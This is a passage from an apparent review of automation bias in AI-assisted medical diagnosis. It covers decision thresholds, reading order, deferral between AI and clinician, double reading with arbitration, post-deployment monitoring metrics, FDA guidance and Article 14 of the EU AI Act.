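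In the eye-tracking experiment, the AI's misses badly hurt readers' performance, but its false flags did not. Taib and colleagues then proposed that makers prioritize reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false flags. Whether this is good advice depends on how many false flags readers actually dismiss.

Suppose a maker lowers the threshold in the example to raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and readers find 80% of marked cancers and 40% of unmarked ones. The three newly marked cancers then lead to about 1.2 extra diagnoses. If readers dismiss 98% of the 790 new false flags, they recall 16 more healthy women, which many screening programmes would accept. If they dismiss only 74%, they recall about 205 more, or 170 for each extra cancer diagnosed, which is slightly worse than the 157 that Fenton's team estimated for the older mammography software.

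In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), pairs of British readers reviewed the cases of 3,124 healthy women whom an AI had flagged for recall, and cleared 2,307 of them (74%). The aneurysm and sham-AI experiments cast more doubt on the assumption that readers can dismiss false flags, because false alarms led many of their readers to recommend extra scans. The assumption fits experienced readers better than novices, and obvious false marks better than plausible ones.

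Readers who dismiss false flags may also dismiss true ones. Cases in which the British readers cleared a cancer that the AI had flagged had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 across all the women with cancer. The extra marks may have distracted the readers or made the AI look unreliable, although these cancers were also harder to see.

False marks also lengthen reading time. In the eye-tracking experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. The researchers therefore added that makers should not increase the number of marks. But lowering an existing model's threshold adds marks, so meeting both requests requires a better model or one that displays fewer of its marks.

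The best threshold also depends on who uses the tool. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, found that retina specialists rarely raised false alarms but varied in how much disease they caught. A very sensitive AI may suit such readers, while readers who call too many cases abnormal may need a more specific one. In the British study, the developer set the threshold separately for each of two screening centres, using 10,000 cases from each.

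A very low threshold can also identify cases that nobody needs to read. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe notes that the AI in the Dutch-led mammography experiment could have flagged every cancer and only half of the healthy women, so the other half would not have needed a radiologist. However, the experiment included only 75 cancers, and a tool that misses 4% of cancers on average would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 75.

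### Asking for the reader's opinion first

Second reading does not change the AI output but hides it until the reader has recorded an opinion. The reader therefore has to examine the evidence before the output can influence what they look for, and any later change to the recorded opinion is deliberate.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when people see the verdict of an AI that is getting steadily worse. Their 48 participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. A randomly chosen half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and answered again.

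The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. Participants had been told only that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer gave no overall protection. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, so everyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

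The 12.5-point gap is not enough to show that answering first is harmful. With 24 people in each group, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that recording an opinion first reliably protects a reader when the machine fails.

The most likely reason is that participants believed the 96% figure. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate on their own in the last block as in the first, but they became less confident. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent AI led them to question themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had deteriorated. Zwaan and colleagues would point out that deferring to it was partly reasonable, given what participants had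 heard about its accuracy. Forming an opinion first can help only if the reader can tell whether that opinion or the AI's deserves more weight.

This result agrees with those of Everett and colleagues and of Pesapane, who also found no clear benefit from answering first.

Answering first can also make readers less receptive to good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to make a provisional decision first found the AI's advice less useful. The heart-sound experiment shows how much good advice people can reject in general. Its participants averaged 81% in the first block, but would have scored 90% by copying the AI.

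*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of software for finding lung nodules, found that reporting took longer when radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's output and less time when they saw both together. In the two studies that compared these methods, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with the slower one. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, describes the same trade-off, with slightly poorer performance when radiologists see the output from the start.

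A hospital might still want to require clinicians to record a first opinion before they see the AI's output, because this makes them keep practising unaided diagnosis. Schlicker and colleagues think that practice may preserve skill.

A narrower version, which shows an alert only after a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal, has better results in practice. The German screening study used this kind of "safety net" alert. It can cause a false alarm, but it can't reassure a radiologist about a missed cancer, because it never labels an image normal. The "normal" tags in the study's worklist undid some of that advantage.

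### Output on request and other prompts to think

Software can also keep its output hidden until the reader asks for it. This spares readers an unwanted suggestion and takes no time when they don't look. Gommers and colleagues are comparing this design with output that appears as soon as the reader opens the case. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* also leaves open whether AI information should appear at once, appear after an initial review, or be switched on and off by the doctor.

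AI output shown only on request does little for findings that readers never see, because a radiologist who has overlooked a tumour has no reason to ask for the AI's opinion. It can still help with findings that readers notice but might misjudge, such as a shadow they are unsure about.

Readers may also ask for help selectively, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. Eisemann and colleagues learned from user feedback that some of the German radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the mammograms tagged as normal in a batch, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. One reason was that the ordinary software made it easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues who weren't using the AI. These radiologists were therefore using the AI mainly on mammograms where its mistake would be to tag a cancer as normal.

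Recording a first opinion is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason it through. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI. They include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to name an alternative.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it less often than people who received ordinary explanations. But the steps that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, which matters because clinicians may be free to ignore the software or switch it off.

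The benefit doesn't extend to every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that none of three forcing steps reduced bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need such steps most. Together with the heart-sound results, this suggests that making people think is not enough when it gives them no new way to detect the error.

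### Withholding uncertain output

Software might be able to identify its unreliable outputs when readers can't. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the breast radiologist Manisha Bahl describes a system that sorts mammograms into three zones. Its predictions are reliable in two of them, and it reports a positive finding in one and a negative finding in the other. In the third, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

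Average sensitivity was 61.7% when radiologists read alone, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three-zone system (93% according to the article's summary). Specificity did not differ significantly. These gains are large, but the cases were very different from ordinary screening. Only 66.4% of the women whom radiologists cleared when reading alone were free of cancer. Hall gives no figures for how often radiologists followed the system when it was wrong in one of its two "reliable" zones. Those errors may be the most persuasive, because the output is labelled as reliable.

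The method depends on how well the model can estimate its own uncertainty. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography* reports Dutch research led by Sarah Verboom, who warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability of cancer a model gives is not always a good guide to its certainty. Her team tried several measures of uncertainty and chose one based on entropy, which is highest when the model's average probability for the most suspicious region is close to 50% and falls as it approaches 0% or 100%.

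Verboom's team used the AI's certainty to decide which mammograms radiologists needed to read. The AI decided a case alone when its certainty was high enough, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of cases. The rates of recall (from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 women) and cancer detection (from 6.7 to 6.6) barely changed.

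### Dividing cases between AI and human

Agarwal and colleagues argued for dividing cases in this way because radiologists are poor at combining an AI's evidence with their own. The rule for who reads which case should consider both the AI's uncertainty and how accurately radiologists read such cases. Sending a difficult case to a radiologist is pointless if radiologists do even worse than the AI on cases like it.

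Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, developed an algorithm called CoDoC that takes both into account. It works with any diagnostic AI that gives a score, without changing the AI itself:

1. Collect past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's decision without AI, and the true diagnosis.
2. Divide them into four groups: diseased cases that the clinician caught or missed, and healthy cases that the clinician cleared or wrongly called diseased. For each group, draw a smooth curve of how often each AI score occurs.
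3. For every possible score, calculate whether handing such cases to the clinician would do more good than harm.
4. When a new case arrives, look up its score. If handing over helps, the clinician reads the case without seeing the AI's output. Otherwise, the AI's decision stands.

For scores below the AI's threshold, which the AI would call healthy, the calculation in the third step amounts to:

*advantage of handing over = λ × C − (1 − λ) × F*

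*C* is the share of all diseased cases that have this score and that the clinician would catch, and *F* is the share of all healthy cases that have this score and that the clinician would call diseased. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. Above the threshold, the gain comes from healthy people the clinician would clear, and the loss comes from diseased people the clinician would miss.

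Suppose that 10% of cancers and 4% of healthy women have AI scores just below the threshold, and that radiologists would catch 60% of those cancers and recall 10% of those healthy women. Having radiologists read these cases would raise sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.4 points, so they should read them if sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally. Suppose also that the lowest scores include 0.5% of cancers and 60% of healthy women, and that radiologists would catch 40% of those cancers and recall 4% of those healthy women. Having radiologists read these cases would raise sensitivity by 0.2 points and lower specificity by 2.4 points, so with the same weights the AI should decide.

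CoDoC's smooth curves matter when there are few past cases with disease. A simpler method picks the cut-off scores that worked best on past cases, but many cut-offs may fit a small set equally well and then fail on new patients. The two methods performed almost identically with large sets, but CoDoC did better with small ones.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. The table compares two settings of the algorithm. In both, the algorithm referred cases to the usual pair of radiologists.

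| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first setting, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The second setting is less impressive than it looks, because Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than the radiologists' by allowing a margin of 5 percentage points. Among 1,000 women, losing one point of specificity means about ten more false alarms, while roughly half an extra cancer is detected.

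In tests with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three but made no difference to the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers set CoDoC's cut-offs using the test cases themselves, an advantage it would not have in practice. It still barely improved on those two programs. Handing cases to the clinician on the basis of the AI's score has no benefit if the clinician is no better than the AI at any score.

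All of these results come from simulations that used decisions clinicians had made years earlier, when they were reading every case. A radiologist who receives only the cases an AI couldn't settle will see far more cancer than usual and may become more willing to recall women, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues predict for high-risk lists.

Letting an AI decide a case alone prevents its output from misleading a reader, but also means that nobody can correct it. In the Dutch simulation, the AI would have confidently cleared a 52-year-old woman whose cancer one of two radiologists had found, and it would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom said that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

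*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study of actual screening in which radiologists did not read the two-thirds of mammograms that the AI classified as low-risk. They found 15% more cancers, and recalls also rose by nearly 15%. These results agree with the simulations on workload but not on recalls.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained software to send each question about a chest X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's output. They used readings of 324 X-rays with and without AI. Used for every question, the three options were almost equally accurate, at 92.0%, 91.9% and 92.3%, but choosing between them for each question raised accuracy to 97.5%. The software needed a radiologist for only 38% of the decisions.

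The method performed just as well when given only which of 14 findings was in question, without the image or the AI's score. A fixed list of who should judge each finding might therefore have captured most of the gain. But Sun and colleagues had merged several radiologists' opinions into one, so the result doesn't show how the method would work for any individual radiologist. They repeated the test on two larger collections, but had to simulate the AI-aided readings.

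The division of work between reader and AI can also depend on how certain the reader is. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, had four junior radiologists in Iran record an opinion before and after seeing an AI's output. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided the cases that a radiologist marked as uncertain, or if the more serious of the two opinions had prevailed. Using the more serious opinion would have raised the area under the curve from 0.83 for unaided reading to 0.88. However, the test was easier for the AI than clinical work would be, because the researchers had left out cases that experts had originally graded "probably benign", which are among the hardest to settle.

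### Independent double reading with arbitration

A programme can use an AI as one of two independent readers rather than let it decide alone. The human reader never sees the AI's output, so a missing mark can't falsely reassure them. If the two disagree, a further reader or a pair of readers arbitrates. The AI can influence only those cases, and by then the human reader has already formed an opinion without it.

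Warren and colleagues tested this arrangement on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every proposed recall. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated these cases again, both for the original two human readers and for the first reader paired with the AI. They could see the AI's marks.

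In the "before" rows of the table, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her. Next-round cancers are those found at the next screening, three years later.

| | Two human readers | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers recalled, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers recalled, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers recalled, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
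| Next-round cancers recalled, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's additional false alarms, but also most of its advantage in finding cancers early. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers. The safeguard worked well in that the arrangement was about as accurate as ordinary practice, though this is disappointing for early detection.

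The readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it before or at the next screening. Better judgement could not have prevented all of these errors. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position, the AI had marked only the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. The readers also overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women, so they were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled it, and they had little to help them identify the other 4%. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark, telling readers whether the AI sees a mass or calcium deposits, and having the AI compare earlier mammograms, as the readers did, but they did not test any of these changes.

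The safeguard saves less work than removing one reader would suggest. Human readings fell by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI couldn't process. But the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% and 44%, respectively.

Arbitration also can't correct an error that both readers make, a limit emphasised in the study of eye photographs. If the human and the AI both miss a cancer, they don't disagree, so no arbitrator sees the case. A programme should therefore choose an AI partly for how much its misses differ from those of the human readers. EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, will soon begin recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

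### Keeping a language model's opinion separate

A language model's answer is harder to keep independent of the doctor's opinion, because doctors usually include their suspicions in the question, and these can sway the answer even if the model is told to analyze the case independently. It is safer for the software to get the model's answer from the patient's notes alone and withhold it until the doctor has entered a diagnosis.

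The software could then display the two answers side by side and mark where they differ. If the doctor then discusses the case with the model, the software could label the later replies as generated after the model received the doctor's view. Nobody has yet tested this design with doctors and a model that is sometimes wrong.

Even this design can't guarantee independence. A doctor who suspects pneumonia asks about coughing and fever, so the notes will record those answers but contain little about a swollen leg that might suggest a clot. The model would not see the doctor's diagnosis, but that diagnosis would still have shaped the evidence it receives. Software that takes the history directly from the patient would avoid some of this problem.

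A model can list alternative diagnoses to counter premature closure, but the experiments described earlier suggest that this helps mainly when the list includes the right disease. It can also show evidence against the leading diagnosis, which gives the doctor something to check, especially if each point refers to a particular test result or symptom. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem.

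The same review describes two other ideas from outside medicine. People found errors in a data analysis more easily when it was broken into separate steps and assumptions that they could edit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better. The second result is a reason to be cautious about interfaces that withhold a model's reasoning to make doctors think.

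Cues about an answer's likely accuracy have the most direct support of the interface measures for language models, based on the trial of AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a useful model for testing the other measures. The study was designed to measure whether physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis more often when they could see it than when they couldn't.

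## Monitoring tools in use and what regulators require

When a regulator or hospital approves a decision aid, it knows how the software performed on one set of past cases, usually with one group of readers. The software, cases and readers can all change afterwards. Brady and colleagues tell users to expect any fixed algorithm to become less accurate over time as patients, scanners and imaging protocols change. An update can also alter the results. They cite a commercial breast-screening AI whose recall rate changed so much after an update that the decision threshold had to be reset.

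How readers use the software also changes over time. The American radiologists who used software to find lung clots rejected far fewer of its positive findings by the second year. If some of them had stopped checking, testing only the software would not have revealed this.

### Checking the tool itself

The radiology societies' guidance deals mostly with the tool's own accuracy. Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals re-evaluate every AI model at least once a year, preferably on recent local cases, and consider doing so again when the maker releases a new version. They describe several ways to notice a problem sooner:

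- Run the AI regularly on a reserved set of difficult cases. The images never change, so any change in the results must come from the software.
- Count the AI's findings each month and investigate if the number moves outside its normal range.
- Record the scanner, the imaging protocol and the patients' characteristics, and retest the AI if these change.
- Count the examinations that the AI failed to process.

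These checks detect different problems. The reserved set would miss a fault caused by a new scanner, because the set's images came from the old one, but a record of each scanner's results could reveal it. Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital where an AI for brain bleeds starts to do worse, and the hospital uses its records to trace the problem to one CT machine after a software upgrade. They also want each hospital to decide in advance whom to notify and whether to keep using the AI during an investigation.

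Most hospitals seem to do much less than this. In a survey that the guidance cites, a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's diagnostic accuracy.

Before buying a tool, a hospital can run it on past examinations that radiologists read without it. Brady and colleagues propose calculating an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of true findings that only the AI detected divided by the number radiologists reported. If radiologists had reported 200 lung clots and the AI correctly found another 10, the rate would be 5%.

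The same data could also show how many clots readers might miss by relying on the AI. If the AI missed 20 of the 200 clots that radiologists had reported, it might falsely reassure a reader in those 20 cases. The hospital would still not know how many of the 10 clots its readers would find with the AI's help, or how many of the 20 they would miss because of it.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

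Once a tool is in use, the easiest thing to measure is how often readers' reports agree with it. Brady and colleagues suggest using the radiologist's final report as a substitute for the truth in continuous monitoring, though they note it may be less reliable than the labels used in the original validation. But the radiologist wrote the report after seeing the AI's output, so agreement rises both when readers accept correct output and when they defer to mistakes.

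Suppose two hospitals each read 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no answer. At each hospital, readers alone would get 800 cases right and the tool alone would get 900 right, and the readers' errors are independent of the tool's. Both are then right in 720 cases, only the tool in 180, only the reader in 80, and neither in 20. Readers at Hospital A are good at telling when the tool is right, while readers at Hospital B adopt its answer in 60% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong.

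| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 180 | 144 | 108 |
| Right answers abandoned, out of 80 | 12 | 48 |
| RAIR (adopting the tool's answer when only it is right) | 80% | 60% |
| RSR (keeping one's own answer when only it is right) | 85% | 40% |
| Final agreement with the tool | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Final accuracy | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Agreement with the tool is the same at both hospitals, but readers at Hospital B make twice as many errors and are less accurate than the tool alone. If readers at a third hospital accepted every output, agreement would be 100% even if the tool's accuracy had fallen to 60%.

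### What a hospital would have to record

To tell these hospitals apart, someone has to know who was right before the reader saw the output. That takes five pieces of information about each case:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The reader's opinion before the output appeared | Shows whether the reader changed their mind |
| The output as displayed, with the software version and threshold | Shows what the reader saw, and links errors to updates |
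| The final report | Shows the reader's decision |
| Later confirmation, such as a biopsy or follow-up | Shows who was right |
| Patient group and scanner | Shows where the errors are concentrated |

A hospital can use these records to count harmful reversals and calculate RAIR and RSR. It can't do this unless readers record an opinion before seeing the AI's output, although that step did not reliably protect them in the experiments. Because the step takes time, a hospital might use it only for a random sample of cases.

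Confirming whether the reader or the tool was right is harder than recording their findings. Patients with a suspicious finding from either one get further tests, but patients with none usually don't. A hospital that checks only the suspicious cases won't discover disease that both missed, so it also has to follow up the other patients, for example by matching its screening records with a cancer registry over the next two or three years.

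An overall figure can also hide a problem in one group of patients. Hospital A's readers kept their correct answer in 68 of 80 cases. Suppose 10 of the 80 involved women with very dense breasts, and readers kept their correct answer in only five of those. RSR would be 50% in that group and 90% in the other 70 cases. With only 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure would run from 19% to 81%, so the hospital couldn't be sure there was a problem.

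### How many examinations it takes

The most dangerous errors, such as missed cancers, accumulate the slowest. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the tool misses 10% of cancers, it misses 0.6 per 1,000 examinations, so it would take about 167,000 examinations to collect 100 missed cancers. A service that reads 50,000 a year would need more than three years, plus time for follow-up, and the maker might update the software before then.

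Only some of these 100 cancers can be used to measure harmful reversals, because a reader can abandon a correct answer only after reaching one. If readers alone would find 40% of the cancers that the tool misses, only 40 of the 100 count towards RSR. An RSR of 70% based on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Detecting a change takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 80% to 70%, a monitoring programme would need about 290 such cancers before the change and 290 after it. At 0.24 per 1,000 examinations, that is about 1.2 million examinations in each period. Detecting the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take ten times as many examinations.

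False alarms are much easier to study than missed cancers. A tool with 90% specificity produces about 100 false flags in 1,000 screening examinations, so a single hospital could learn within weeks how often its readers accept them. The risk is that the hospital will monitor false alarms closely because it has the data, and assume from a good result that its readers also miss few cancers.

### Registries, planted cases and unaided reading

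By pooling their data, twenty services of that size would collect the 100 missed cancers in about two months of screening. Brady and colleagues favour registries that combine AI output, examination details and patient characteristics from many sites, so that a hospital can compare its results with others'. When they wrote, such registries were still pilot projects, and the group thought continuous monitoring would be too expensive for most institutions to build themselves.

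The German screening study pooled records from 12 sites, where the software recorded its output for women in both groups, including those whose radiologists never saw it. The researchers could therefore compare how radiologists read mammograms tagged "normal" with and without seeing the tag. Those who saw it found a smaller share of the cancers among these mammograms, but even with more than a quarter of a million of them, the difference was only slightly larger than chance could explain.

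A registry works only if the pooled cases are comparable. Sites may use different versions and thresholds, and averaging can hide a problem at one hospital. A registry that compares output only with final reports would also repeat the problem with agreement on a larger scale.

Hospitals can plant test cases instead of waiting for rare errors to occur. The hospital inserts an old case with a known diagnosis and a known AI error into the ordinary worklist, then intercepts the report before it can affect anyone's care. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed that the method is feasible by slipping test mammograms into a hospital's ordinary workload, though their study did not involve AI.

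Radiologists in that experiment missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, which is an argument against relying on separate tests. Readers in Britain's breast-screening programme already interpret sets of difficult mammograms in a scheme called PERFORMS, but they know they are being tested.

Planting too many cases would change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. A service with 50,000 examinations a year has about 300 cancers, of which the tool misses 30. Planting 100 cancers that the tool missed over a year would raise its apparent miss rate from 10% to about a third, which might make readers more careful. The hospital could plant fewer, or mix in cases that the tool got right, but either choice gives it less information for the effort.

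Periodic unaided reading tests whether readers do better with the tool than without it. A hospital could withhold the output for a random sample of examinations and compare the results. It would need about 97,000 examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one found in Germany (6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without). If the AI helps that much, nearly 100 women whose examinations were read without it would miss an earlier diagnosis.

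Showing the AI output only after the reader has recorded an opinion largely avoids that drawback and still measures unaided skill. The colonoscopy studies also measured unaided skill, by following doctors when they worked without AI. Their conflicting results suggest that one hospital's figures would be hard to interpret without a comparison group.

### Is review by a clinician enough?

Hospitals could do without much of this monitoring if clinicians reliably caught a tool's mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions. Brady and colleagues cite this experiment in their guidance, but they still partly assume that clinicians catch mistakes, writing that users typically identify an AI's failures before they finalise the report.

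Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) conclude in *Automation Bias and Assistive AI* that review by a clinician is not a sufficient safeguard. Their editorial discusses an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were free to overrule deliberately biased AI models. The models' errors still made the clinicians less accurate, even when they could see heatmaps.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the clinician as becoming the "final filter" for AI output but warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. If so, improving a tool reduces the number of errors but also makes clinicians less likely to catch those that remain.

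Clinicians working with AI have done well in large screening studies, which is the main counterargument, but good overall results don't show that they are catching the AI's errors. In the lung pathology trial, the pathologists let most of the AI's errors stand. AI still made them much more accurate because it was so rarely wrong, so the patients' main protection was the software's accuracy.

Brady and colleagues judge the risk more usefully by asking, for each kind of error, how often it will occur, how likely someone is to notice it, how likely that person is to correct it, and what happens to the patient if it isn't corrected. Review can be enough for a mark on a nipple shadow, which may be frequent but easy to dismiss, and still not be enough for an unmarked faint cancer, which may be rare but almost impossible to notice.

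### The FDA's guidance on decision support

American law uses the clinician's ability to review software to decide whether the FDA regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes as an incremental update of the 2022 guidance. To escape regulation as a device, the software must:

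1. not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes mammograms, X-rays, pathology slides or heart tracings fails the first criterion and remains a device, however well its output is explained. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results may fall outside the FDA's oversight. Under the 2026 guidance, even a program that offers a single diagnosis can fall outside it if the alternatives are highly improbable and the program meets the other criteria.

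The FDA considers automation bias under the fourth criterion. It reasons that the bias increases in emergencies, when clinicians have too little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion. A program that estimates the risk of a future heart problem from ordinary records might not be regulated as a device, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would be. A sepsis alert such as Epic's would seem to fail the criterion for the same reason.

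The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance put the limit on time-critical software under the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), moving it doesn't change the FDA's overall approach, and makers still don't know exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers:

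- state who should use the software and for which patients;
- list the information it needs;
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, including the patients in the data and the results;
- show the clinician relevant facts about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The agency also warns against overloading clinicians with information and says some makers may need to test whether users can work with the display. These are recommendations, so a maker can make independent review possible in another way.

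This approach depends on whether a clinician can review a recommendation. Its weakness is that makers don't have to show that clinicians who do so reject the wrong ones. Doctors using the dermatology system CORA could read the passages behind its answers, but they often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The evidence on urgency is also weaker than the guidance implies. Pathologists relied on AI slightly more under a ten-second countdown, but they did not make harmful reversals more often.

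The guidance places no duties on hospitals. Other American rules require them to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Those rules are poorly suited to missed cancers because the hospital would first have to suspect that the software had influenced the reader.

The FDA has taken two steps that may lead to more guidance, but neither creates a new requirement. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

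### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written automation bias into law. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected performance;
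- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The maker can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

At the end of 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the start date at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. This delays the requirement for medical devices by one year, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. One reason is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines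 and had published only one standard by then.

The European Union applies these rules to systems sold before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Article 14 might therefore never apply to an older mammography AI used in a private clinic.

The requirements could also become narrower. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lets the Commission limit parts of it, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits.

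Hospitals will have their own duties from the same dates. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, report risks and incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. This minimum is too short for studying missed cancers. For the 18 women described earlier whose cancers were found after a normal screening result, the median delay was 239 days, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the AI's output for at least half of them.

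The European Union already requires makers and users of AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although it weakened this duty in 2026. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on makers and paying too little attention to design and context as causes of automation bias. It also doubts that an awareness requirement would be easy to enforce. The experiments support this criticism. Planted errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on language models, so a warning in the instructions is unlikely to achieve much.

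A more enforceable rule would require evidence of what readers do when the tool is wrong. Article 14 sets no limit on how often clinicians may adopt wrong output, and neither it nor the FDA's guidance specifically requires anyone to measure how often they do. Before sale, a maker could supply this evidence from a reader study, where an enriched test set provides enough errors. Hospitals could then use pooled records to check whether the results hold in practice.

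### How jurors assign blame

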